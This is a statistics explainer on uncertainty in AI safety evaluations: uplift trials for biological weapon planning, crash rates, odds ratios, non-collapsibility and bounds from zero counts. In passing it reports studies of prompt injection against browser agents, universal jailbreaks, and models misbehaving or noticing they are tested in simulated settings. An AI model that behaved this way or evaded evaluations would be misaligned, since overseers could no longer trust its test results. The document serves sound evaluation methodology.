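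The direct estimate assumes little beyond random assignment and independent participants, but it does not count partial progress by participants who did not complete all three tasks. The hierarchical model assumes that AI affects different laboratory tasks to a similar degree, and its estimate of how much the effect varies is based on only five tasks. The estimate of 1.42 further assumes that the new task resembles those five. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so help with the first could raise success at the second. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not cleanly separate AI's effect on a single task from the effects of prerequisites, timing and participants' choices.

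The model's estimate is probably the better guess at how much AI helped, but the direct estimate is the safer answer to the question the trial was designed to test. Neither establishes that AI helped or hindered. The interval did exclude 1 in one supplementary analysis, where the risk ratio for cell culture was 1.28 (interval 1.02 to 1.63) among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. That analysis leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, so the two groups may no longer be comparable.

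Hong and colleagues conclude that an average effect above about 2.6 is unlikely for novices who had four hours of training and used the models of mid-2025. One of the trial's senior authors, who works at the nonprofit evaluator METR, writes in reflections published by METR that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real-world uplift.

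### Anthropic's uplift multiples

Anthropic's uplift trials have mostly tested written plans. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a laboratory pilot with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, although both groups did surprisingly well. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic.

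That trial appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reports uplifts of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. In its threat analysis, it treated an uplift of 2.8 times or less as acceptable and one of 5 times or more as a significant additional risk.

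Anthropic does not define the ± figures in its account of the trial, and the ratio's uncertainty depends heavily on what they mean. Applying Fieller's method to Claude Opus 4's result gives the following intervals.

| Meaning of ± 13% | Standard error of each average | 95% interval for the uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation among nine participants | 4.3 points | 1.8 to 3.9 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 6.6 points | 1.6 to 5.4 |
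| Standard error | 13 points | 1.05 upwards, with no limit |

These intervals use the normal distribution, which makes them somewhat too narrow for such small groups. Even so, all three extend past 2.8, so the trial could not show that the uplift was acceptable, although the estimate of 2.53 was below the line. Anthropic similarly judged the result too close to the line to rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include stricter safeguards against help with such weapons.

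The upper threshold, an uplift of 5 times, is also impossible to reach if the control group scores above 20%, because the maximum score is 100%. If the control group scores 25%, even perfect plans would give an uplift of only 4 times. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends on how well people do without AI, as well as on how much the model helps them.

These multiples are not comparable with Active Site's risk ratios. They are ratios of average rubric scores, and a score 2.5 times as high does not mean that a plan is 2.5 times as likely to work. In Anthropic's trial, every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure. If the trial had instead counted plans without critical failures, both groups would have scored zero and the ratio would have been undefined.

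Anthropic ran a related trial on virology protocols for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. A summary of the system card, hugobowne's *Section 2*, reports average scores ranging from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. The ratio is again about 2.5, but the task was different, so the similarity is weak evidence about whether models had improved.

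Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 from an exercise with teams of experts. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The ratio of the two estimates is 1.8, but both are graders' judgements rather than measured rates, because no control group did the work without the model.

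The change of measure follows a change in what Anthropic assesses. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company already treats several of its models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons, and its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. The reviewers ask the company to run larger evaluations with human participants.

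### Rates per unit of exposure

Data from deployed systems are often counts over some exposure, such as harmful answers per million conversations or crashes per million miles. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The standard error of the log rate ratio is then √(1/x₁ + 1/x₀), which is the earlier formula without the −1/n terms.

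For small counts there is an exact method. Let the two systems have expected counts μ₁ and μ₀, and suppose that they produce m events in total. The probability that x of these came from the first system is the probability of x and m − x events, divided by the probability of m events overall:

[e^(−μ₁) μ₁ˣ/x!] × [e^(−μ₀) μ₀ᵐ⁻ˣ/(m − x)!] ÷ [e^(−μ₁−μ₀) (μ₁ + μ₀)ᵐ/m!].

The exponential terms cancel, leaving a binomial probability:

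[m!/(x!(m − x)!)] × πˣ(1 − π)ᵐ⁻ˣ, where π = μ₁/(μ₁ + μ₀).

Two Poisson counts have become one binomial count, with a single unknown share π. If the exposures are T₁ and T₀, the rate ratio is

[π/(1 − π)] × T₀/T₁.

An evaluator can therefore find an interval for π and convert its two ends.

In the running example, the new model gave 6 of the 18 harmful answers. The lower Clopper-Pearson limit for π is the value at which the probability of 6 or more would be 2.5%, and the upper limit is the value at which the probability of 6 or fewer would be 2.5%. These limits are 13.3% and 59.0%. If both models had the same number of conversations, they convert to a rate ratio of 0.15 to 1.44. This interval is wider than the log method's because the exact method guarantees at least 95% coverage, and its actual coverage is usually higher because counts are whole numbers.

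### Waymo's crash comparison

The robotaxi company Waymo has driven enough miles to make the sampling error in its crash rates small. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Waymo computes confidence intervals for such reductions with the Clopper-Pearson method.

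The published figures imply about 183 Waymo crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. The benchmark comes from billions of miles of human driving, so almost all the sampling error is in Waymo's count. The standard error of the log ratio is about 1/√183, or 0.074, which gives an interval of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in crashes. In Waymo's example using an earlier set of 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles, adding more human driving to the benchmark hardly changes the interval once the benchmark exceeds 100 million miles.

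Serious-injury crashes are much rarer. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than the benchmark predicts, or about 3 instead of 58. An exact Poisson interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. Three events are enough to show a large reduction because the expected number is so much higher.

The human benchmark is a bigger source of uncertainty than sampling error. It uses police-reported crashes and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo reweights these rates towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

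Waymo also raises the human benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes it assumes are missing from police records. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.57 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The correction changes the result by 8 percentage points, compared with about 3 in either direction from sampling error. Waymo's interval does not include uncertainty about the under-reporting rate, which the company notes may vary from place to place.

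A mismatch of units would also distort the ratio. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the first figure as the benchmark instead of the second would make a robotaxi fleet look about 1.7 times as dangerous relative to human drivers.

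Waymo's benchmark represents the average human driver, including drunk drivers and people in old cars. A stricter benchmark gives a slightly smaller reduction in injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than for latest-generation human-driven vehicles.

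Unlike human-driven cars, robotaxis also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes from several companies between 2021 and 2024. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of comparable human ones, but the driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger. Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in severity to empty cars. Because empty cars do prevent injuries, Waymo's figure can be correct about injuries per mile and still overstate how much better its software drives.

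## Log-odds and odds ratios

In the running example, the odds ratio for harm is 0.49 (95% interval about 0.18 to 1.33), nearly the same as the risk ratio of 0.5 (0.19 to 1.32). The two measures differ widely at higher harm rates. An odds ratio also depends on which other variables the analyst adjusts for, even in a perfectly balanced experiment, so odds ratios from different studies are often not comparable.

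### Why analysts use log-odds

Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to add effects together. Suppose a safeguard cuts the harm rate from 3% to 1.5%. Two more safeguards that each took off 1.5 percentage points would bring the rate to −1.5%. If each of the three safeguards halves the odds instead, the rate falls to 1.52%, then 0.77%, then 0.39%, and never reaches zero.

Log-odds also treat harm and safety symmetrically. A 3% chance of a harmful answer has log-odds of −3.48, and the 97% chance of a harmless one has log-odds of +3.48. Risk ratios lack this symmetry. In OpenAI's hacking tests, where refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%, the risk ratio is 1.55 for refusals and 0.21 for non-refusals, and a reader can't calculate either figure from the other alone. The odds ratio is 7.5 for refusals and 1/7.5, or 0.13, for non-refusals.

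The main practical reason is logistic regression, a method for estimating several effects on a yes-or-no outcome at once. It assumes that effects add up on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of harm = b + c₁ + c₂ + …

Here b is a baseline and each c is the effect of one condition, such as the language of the prompt. The odds ratio for that condition is e^c. In the running example, if the only condition is which model answered, the baseline is −3.48 for the old model and the effect of the new one is −0.71. The odds ratio is therefore e^(−0.71), or 0.49.

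Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study, that odds ratios are more informative than differences between rates. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is a much larger relative change. Rises from 1% to 2%, from 5% to 10%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds, and they consider it desirable to treat these changes as equal. That suits their purpose of finding out what influences a model's behaviour, but it is less suitable for predicting total harm. Over 1,000 prompts, the rise from 1% to 2% adds 10 harmful answers, while the rise from 33% to 50% adds 170.

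### Standard errors and the Woolf interval

The log-odds of p are ln p − ln(1 − p), so their slope is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/[p(1 − p)].

The delta method multiplies this slope by the standard error of the observed share:

1/[p(1 − p)] × √( p(1 − p)/n ) = 1/√( np(1 − p) ).

For x harmful answers among n prompts, this standard error is the square root of 1/x + 1/(n − x), which is 0.29 for the old model's log-odds and 0.41 for the new model's. An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the old model's log-odds converts to a harm rate of 1.7% to 5.2%, the same as the Wilson interval to one decimal place.

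The log odds ratio is the difference between two log-odds, so with separate samples of prompts the variances add. Its standard error is

√( 1/x₁ + 1/(n₁ − x₁) + 1/x₀ + 1/(n₀ − x₀) ).

Woolf proposed the resulting interval in 1955, according to *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples* (Agresti, 1999). In the running example, the standard error is √(1/6 + 1/394 + 1/12 + 1/388), or 0.505. The log odds ratio is −0.708, so its interval runs from −1.698 to 0.281, which gives 0.18 to 1.33 for the odds ratio. As with the risk ratio, the two counts of harmful answers contribute almost all the variance. If a large majority of answers were harmful, the counts of harmless answers would limit the precision instead.

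### Bias and the one-half correction

The second derivative of the log-odds is (2p − 1)/[p²(1 − p)²]. Putting this into the general bias formula, ½ f″(p) × p(1 − p)/n, gives

bias ≈ (2p − 1) / [2np(1 − p)].

The bias is zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, so the estimated log-odds are too extreme on average. With 400 prompts, the formulas give:

| True harm rate | Standard error | Bias | Bias as a share of standard error |
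|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.293 | −0.040 | 14% |
| 1.5% | 0.411 | −0.082 | 20% |

The two biases partly cancel in the log odds ratio, as they do in the log risk ratio, leaving a net bias of about −0.04, or 8% of the standard error.

A simple adjustment removes most of the bias. The analyst adds one half to both the harmful and the harmless count before taking the log-odds:

ln[ (x + ½) / (n − x + ½) ].

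To see why one half is the right amount, suppose the analyst adds some small number c to each count. This raises the logarithm of the harmful count by about c/(np) and the logarithm of the harmless count by about c/[n(1 − p)]. The log-odds therefore rise by

c/(np) − c/[n(1 − p)] = c(1 − 2p) / [np(1 − p)].

When c is ½, this is exactly the bias with its sign reversed. The correction works at every rate, so the analyst does not need to know p. Agresti credits the estimator to papers by Haldane and Anscombe in 1956, and the matching interval to Gart in 1966.

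In the running example, the correction changes the odds ratio from 0.49 to 0.51, with an interval of 0.20 to 1.33. The correction has a small effect on any one evaluation, but it removes almost all of the average error. If the new model's true rate is 1.5%, its corrected log-odds are too low by about 0.002 on average.

Some analysts add one half only when a count is zero, because the log-odds would otherwise be undefined. *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios* (Walter, 1985) compares this practice with always adding one half. For various small sample sizes and odds ratios, Walter used every possible table of results to calculate each method's bias and mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation. Always adding one half usually did better on both, so he advises against adding it only when a count is zero, except possibly when the analyst has good advance estimates of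 the two rates.

In the running example, if the true rate is 1.5%, a count of zero is so rare that an analyst using the selective rule would almost never apply the correction. The log-odds would then be about 0.10 too low on average.

Walter also shows that Schaefer's general bias correction for logistic regression reduces to Haldane's estimator when the regression has a single binary variable. Logistic regression coefficients therefore have the same kind of small-sample bias. Agresti cautions that a nearly unbiased estimate is not necessarily the right center for a confidence interval, and the corrected interval's performance has to be assessed separately.

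### Odds ratios are not risk ratios

The two ratios are related by

odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁).

If both harm rates are low, the last factor is close to 1 (0.985 in the running example). But if one model gives harmful answers to 80% of prompts and another to 50%, the factor is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The risk ratio is 1.6, so the odds ratio is 4. Reading that odds ratio as "four times as many harmful answers" would imply a harm rate of 200%, which is impossible.

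The odds ratio's interval also looks much wider at these rates. With 400 prompts per model, the 95% interval is 1.43 to 1.79 for the risk ratio and 2.9 to 5.5 for the odds ratio. The evidence for a difference is about equally strong on both scales, since the log of each ratio is more than eight standard errors from zero.

Järviniemi and colleagues explain in a figure caption that an odds ratio of 2 loosely corresponds to a doubling of the rate of bad behaviour. This approximation gets worse as the behaviour becomes more common. In one test in their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to escalate a security incident in about 1.2% of runs, and doubling the odds would give 2.5%. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved as an email assistant in 89% of runs, and doubling the odds would give only 94%.

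### Non-collapsibility

A less familiar problem with odds ratios arises when an analyst combines groups of prompts. Suppose an evaluator tests a model with and without a jailbreak on two equal-sized groups of prompts.

| Prompts | Harmful with jailbreak | Harmful without | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 272 of 340 (80%) | 170 of 340 (50%) | 30 points | 1.6 | 4 |
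| Group B | 68 of 340 (20%) | 20 of 340 (5.9%) | 14 points | 3.4 | 4 |
| Both | 340 of 680 (50%) | 190 of 680 (27.9%) | 22 points | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The odds ratio is 4 in each group but 2.6 when the groups are pooled. Confounding cannot explain the drop, because both conditions have the same mix of prompts, and neither can sampling error, because exact rates would produce the same drop. The pooled risk ratio and risk difference, by contrast, lie between the values for the two groups.

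A measure is collapsible if, whenever it has the same value in every group, it also has that value when the groups are combined without confounding. Risk ratios and differences are collapsible, but odds ratios are not. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) shows that the overall risk ratio or difference is always a weighted average of the groups' values. Here, weighting the two risk ratios by the number of harmful answers without the jailbreak (170 and 20) gives 1.8. The paper also shows that no such general weights exist for odds ratios. In this example, both groups have an odds ratio of 4, so no weighted average can equal the overall odds ratio of 2.6.

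Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, trace the problem to the curve that links the two harm rates. If x is the harm rate without the jailbreak, an odds ratio of 4 means that the rate with it is

4x / (1 + 3x).

This curve bends downward because the rate cannot exceed 100%. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the two rates on the curve is lower than the curve's value at the average x. The average rate without the jailbreak is 27.9%. Applying an odds ratio of 4 to that average would give 61%, but the actual average with the jailbreak is 50%. For a constant risk ratio or difference, the graph is a straight line, so averaging before or after applying the effect gives the same result.

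The gap can be very large. Daniel and colleagues construct an example of a randomised treatment whose odds ratio is 10 for every type of person but about 1.6 for the whole population. Kenah (2025), in *Rothman diagrams*, gives a milder case from a study of smoking and deaths among women in Newcastle, where an odds ratio of 1.54 within each of two age groups would become 1.23 in a population split almost evenly between them. Kenah shows that the gap is small unless the groups have very different risks and the odds ratio is far from 1. The gap is also small if harm is rare in every group. For example, if a new model halves the odds of harm in two equal groups where the old model's rates are 5% and 0.5%, the pooled odds ratio is 0.505.

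In the jailbreak example, adjusting for the prompt group also raises the standard error of the log odds ratio, from 0.115 when the analyst ignores the groups to 0.146 when the analyst combines the two groups' separate estimates. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) explains that the two analyses have different estimands, so their standard errors are not directly comparable. The log odds ratio itself rises proportionally more, from 0.95 to 1.39, so adjustment makes the effect easier to detect. The adjusted estimate is 9.5 standard errors from zero, compared with 8.3 for the unadjusted one.

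Two studies of this jailbreak could use identical data and still report different odds ratios, such as 4 in a study that adjusts for the prompt group and 2.6 in one that does not. The higher ratio would not show that the jailbreak worked better in the first study. Likewise, if an odds ratio changes when an analyst adds a variable to the regression, the change does not prove that the variable was a confounder.

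### Odds ratios in recent safety evaluations

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, October 2026), a test of AI agents, has a gap of this kind. It gave 30 models clearly unethical workplace requests, such as excluding single mothers from a hiring process. The models had generic software tools, and a judge model decided whether they had used them to cause harm. Each request came in five languages and in six versions, one without social pressure and five that each added a different kind, such as urgency. The benchmark also tested each request under two system prompts (standing instructions to the model), a neutral one and one that told the model to refuse harmful requests.

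The overall rate of harmful actions was 2.76% with the ethical prompt and 13.64% with the neutral one, which gives a risk ratio of 4.9 and an odds ratio of 5.6. Bonás and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression that adjusts for model, language, request type and pressure type, and it gives an odds ratio of 11.5 (interval 6.5 to 20.1).

Confounding cannot explain the gap, because every model received the same requests with both system prompts. The regression omits three models that never acted harmfully, because their log-odds are not finite, but omitting them would raise the unadjusted odds ratio by only about 0.1. Non-collapsibility is probably the main cause. The models' overall rates of harmful action ranged from zero to 46%, and if the odds ratio were 11.5 for every model, those differences alone would lower the pooled odds ratio to between 6 and 7. The prompt's effect may also vary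 between models, although the regression assumes it is constant. Bonás and colleagues correctly describe an increase in the odds "by an order of magnitude", but harmful actions became only about five times as common.

Järviniemi and colleagues fitted Bayesian logistic models to 628,653 runs of 23 models in 11 simulated settings. They varied 12 features of each setting independently, such as whether the model's goals conflicted with those of its users. Their software comes from *HiBayES*, the institute's framework for analysing evaluations, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed for data with several levels, such as questions within subjects.

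In one analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues examined what makes the Claude 4.5 models state that they are being tested. A goal conflict changed the odds of this by a factor of 2 at most, less than they had expected. Its effect on the same models' bad behaviour was too large to fit on their graph, largely because of one setting in which the user asks the model to email an objection to a purchase. Without a goal conflict, the models almost never failed to send the email. When the odds in the denominator are that close to zero, even a moderate failure rate produces a very large odds ratio. After reading the transcripts, they suggest that the failures may be innocent, because the models often asked the user for clarification before going ahead.

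These odds ratios apply within a given model and setting, because the analysis has a separate baseline for each model-setting pair. They would probably be somewhat further from 1 if the analysis also included the settings' secondary features, such as how specific the instructions were. The random design prevents confounding by these features, but odds ratios are not collapsible, so adding the features can still change them.

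A single odds ratio can also hide effects in opposite directions. Järviniemi and colleagues found that adding irrelevant material increased bad behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of four models in English and Indic languages, reports the effect of language separately for each model to avoid this problem. The study uses generalized estimating equations, a regression method that estimates an odds ratio averaged over prompts. A mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each prompt instead estimates the odds ratio for a given prompt. That ratio is usually further from 1, so the two methods can give different results on the same data.

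NIST favours wider use of mixed-effects models. In its tests on 22 language models and three capability benchmarks, the mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data. Evaluators can keep this advantage without reporting odds ratios. For example, Luettgau and colleagues fit their models on the log-odds scale but report performance as probabilities. They estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84% of reasoning questions and 47% of coding questions correctly. The ratio of these rates is 1.8, while the odds ratio would be 5.9.

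Daniel and colleagues describe how to turn an adjusted odds ratio into one for the whole population. In the jailbreak example, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict the harm rate for every prompt with the jailbreak, then for every prompt without it, and averages each set of predictions. The averages, 50% and 27.9%, give an odds ratio of 2.6 and a risk ratio of 1.8. Hong and colleagues took a similar approach in the trial of AI help in the laboratory. They simulated results for each participant and task from their fitted log-odds model, then calculated risk ratios from them.

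The averages still depend on the mix of prompts. If nine-tenths of the prompts came from group A, the odds ratio would be 3.4 and the risk ratio 1.6. Results converted in this way are therefore comparable between two studies only if both also average over the same mix of prompts.

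## Zero and very small counts

Suppose the new model gives no harmful answers in 400 prompts, while the old model still gives 12. The plug-in risk ratio is 0, which a report might describe as a 100% reduction. The new model's log-odds are minus infinity, and the log method gives no interval for the ratio. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.5% would give no harmful answers in 13% of such evaluations, since 0.995⁴⁰⁰ is 0.13. These counts are good evidence of a reduction of at least 64%, but not of a larger one.

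### Adding a constant

Analysts often add a small constant c to every count of harmful and harmless answers to avoid dividing by zero. With equal numbers of prompts and counts of 0 and 12, the ratio becomes (0 + c)/(12 + c), so the result depends on their choice of c.

| Constant | Risk ratio | Reduction | 95% interval for the ratio (log method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 99.2% | 0.00002 to 4.2 |
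| 0.5 | 0.040 | 96.0% | 0.002 to 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 92.3% | 0.010 to 0.59 |

The smallest constant gives the largest estimated reduction in harm but also the widest interval, which extends to a fourfold increase. The interval is wide because the variance of the log ratio includes the term 1/c, where c is the constant. That term is 10 when c is 0.1, and the other terms total less than 0.1. The bias argument for adding one half relies on an approximation that fails when the expected count is close to zero, so it does not settle which constant to use.

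In *Exact correction factor for estimating the OR*, Babu, Mani and colleagues (2024) give a medical example with 65 people and one empty cell in the table. Adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 320, and adding 0.2 gives 836. In their simulations, the constant with the smallest typical error is about 0.2 for samples of up to 80 and 0.5 for samples of 500. The best constant also depends on the true rates, which the analyst doesn't know.

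The choice has affected published results. Tsujimoto, Tsutsumi and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of continuity correction methods in Cochrane reviews with single-zero trials*, reanalysed 885 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. In about 30% of them, using the standard correction instead of a method without one changed the pooled odds ratio by a factor of at least 1.25. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, describe a review of antibiotics given during labour to prevent infection in newborns. It reported a ratio of 0.17, but the same three trials give 0.097 without the added constant. The constant's effect is systematic, because adding the same amount to the counts of two groups of similar size always moves their ratio towards 1. Chance could easily produce a larger difference,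 since both estimates have wide intervals.

### The rule of three

A count of zero still limits how high the true rate could be. If the harm rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 400 prompts it gives 0.75%, and the exact bound is 0.746%.

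The rule is best known from a 1983 medical article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats the article's example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, which gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent's known rate was 0.15%, so these data could not show that the new agent was as safe.

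*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the 3/n rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. In a comment on the paper by Winkler and colleagues, Richard Browne proposes 3/(n + 1.7) for smaller samples. With ten prompts, this gives an upper bound of 25.6%, close to the exact 25.9%, while 3/n gives 30%.

The Wilson interval also works at zero, where its upper limit simplifies to 3.84/(n + 3.84), or 0.95% for 400 prompts. This limit is higher partly because the interval is two-sided. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt can make a model misbehave more broadly, uses Wilson intervals for conditions with no misaligned answers.

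The bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent trial. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that prompt injections, which hide instructions in material such as a web page, succeeded against browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in none of 129 test scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the success rate for scenarios of this kind. In Anthropic's test of the earlier Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 environments. If they did the same with Opus 5, counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the bound to 0.23%, which would be too optimistic because ten attempts in one environment are likely to fail for the same reasons.

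### Bounds on a ratio

Dividing the new model's upper bound of 0.75% by the old model's observed 3% gives a ratio of 0.25, but this ignores the uncertainty in the old model's rate. The conditional binomial method for rate ratios allows for both. Each of the 12 harmful answers came from the new model with some probability π, so the chance that none did is (1 − π)¹². Setting this to 2.5%, as in a two-sided 95% interval, gives a π of 26.5%. The conversion in Fay (2022), in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, then gives an upper limit of 0.265/0.735, or 0.36, for the ratio. In general, if the old model gave x₀ harmful answers, the limit is

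(n₀/n₁) × (0.025^(−1/x₀) − 1).

The method treats the counts as Poisson, which is a good approximation for rare harms. With equal numbers of prompts and no harmful answers from the new model, it gives:

| Harmful answers from the old model | Upper limit for the ratio | Reduction the data support |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.42 | None |
| 6 | 0.85 | At least 15% |
| 12 | 0.36 | At least 64% |
| 39 | 0.099 | At least 90% |
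| 371 | 0.010 | At least 99% |

When the new model gives no harmful answers, the result establishes a reduction only if the old model gave at least six. If the old model's harm rate is 3%, an evaluator would need about 12,400 prompts per model, with no harmful answers from the new one, to support a claim of a 99% reduction.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the results of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on each of four models. It counts universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. There were 63 on Grok 4.5, 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the formula above, the rate for each of the last two models is at most 6% of Grok's and at most 23% of Gemini's. These limits are probably somewhat too low, because the attacks combine techniques from a shared set of about 60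 and so are not fully independent.

When counts are very small, a confidence interval and a p-value can also disagree about whether a difference is significant. Fay compares 2 events with 9 over similar exposures. The 95% interval for the ratio just includes 1, but a standard binomial test gives a p-value of 0.033, which would usually count as significant. The two methods define an "extreme" result differently, so an analyst should use the same method for both the interval and the p-value.

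If the zero is in the denominator, the data give a lower limit for the ratio but no upper limit. Suppose the old model gave no harmful answers and the new one gave 6. The new model is at least 1.18 times as harmful, and the true ratio could be in the thousands. Adding one half to each count gives an interval of 0.74 to 235 for the odds ratio, but that upper limit is an artefact of the added constant. Agresti recommends extending the interval to infinity in such cases, because a zero count is consistent with indefinitely large odds ratios.

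Other derived metrics can be just as sensitive to a zero. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses a screening test for a disorder that affects one newborn in 250,000. Smith's daughter was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test's false positive rate is 0 in 13,000, she certainly has the disorder. If it is 1 in 13,000, the probability is 4.9%. If it is 3 in 13,000, the rule-of-three upper bound, the probability is less than 2%. Winkler and colleagues point out that this upper bound is not cautious here, because it makes the disorder look less likely.

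If neither model gives a harmful answer, every ratio from zero to infinity is compatible with the data. Adding a constant to both counts hides this. With equal numbers of prompts, the ratio becomes exactly 1, which looks like evidence of no difference. If the new model answered 400 prompts and the old one 4,000, adding one half to each count would make the new model look ten times as harmful. The evaluator can still bound the difference between the rates. With 400 prompts each, the Wilson interval for each rate runs from 0 to 0.95%, so the rates probably differ by less than one percentage point.

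### How much a clean result proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on Hanley and Lippman-Hand's bound to calculate how far a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Her method compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is some elevated value p, or that it is an acceptable value, here half of p. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its chance under the second. For no harmful answers in n independent prompts, it is

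[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the rate is elevated are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a clean result at the higher rate divided by the chance at the lower rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set, the chance of a clean result is 59% if the rate is 0.1% and 77% if it is 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would, after a clean result, put the probability of the higher one at 44%. Even if the alternative were a model that never gives harmful answers, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59.

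The same formula shows how the value of 400 clean answers depends on the rates in question.

| Rates compared | Likelihood ratio | Odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1.5% | 0.002 | 460 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.13 | 7.5 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.82 | 1.2 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.98 | 1.02 |

Solving for n gives the number of clean answers needed to reduce the likelihood ratio to a chosen threshold τ:

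n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)] ≈ 2 ln(1/τ)/p.

An evaluator needs 138 clean answers to halve the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, 458 to cut those odds tenfold and 915 to cut them a hundredfold. Kaur also calculates that, if the true rate is 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, which is the rule of three in reverse. These counts all grow about tenfold when the rates are ten times lower. Comparing two models takes more prompts, about 4,670 per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability in a two-sided test.

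Kaur derives the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the odds that the model is unsafe have to fall to 1 to 100 before release makes sense. That takes 915 clean answers at a rate of 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%. With 100,000 prompts, even a fully clean result can't halve the odds for rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers need evidence other than benchmarks for harms that rare.

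A single harmful answer has the likelihood ratio

2 × [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹.

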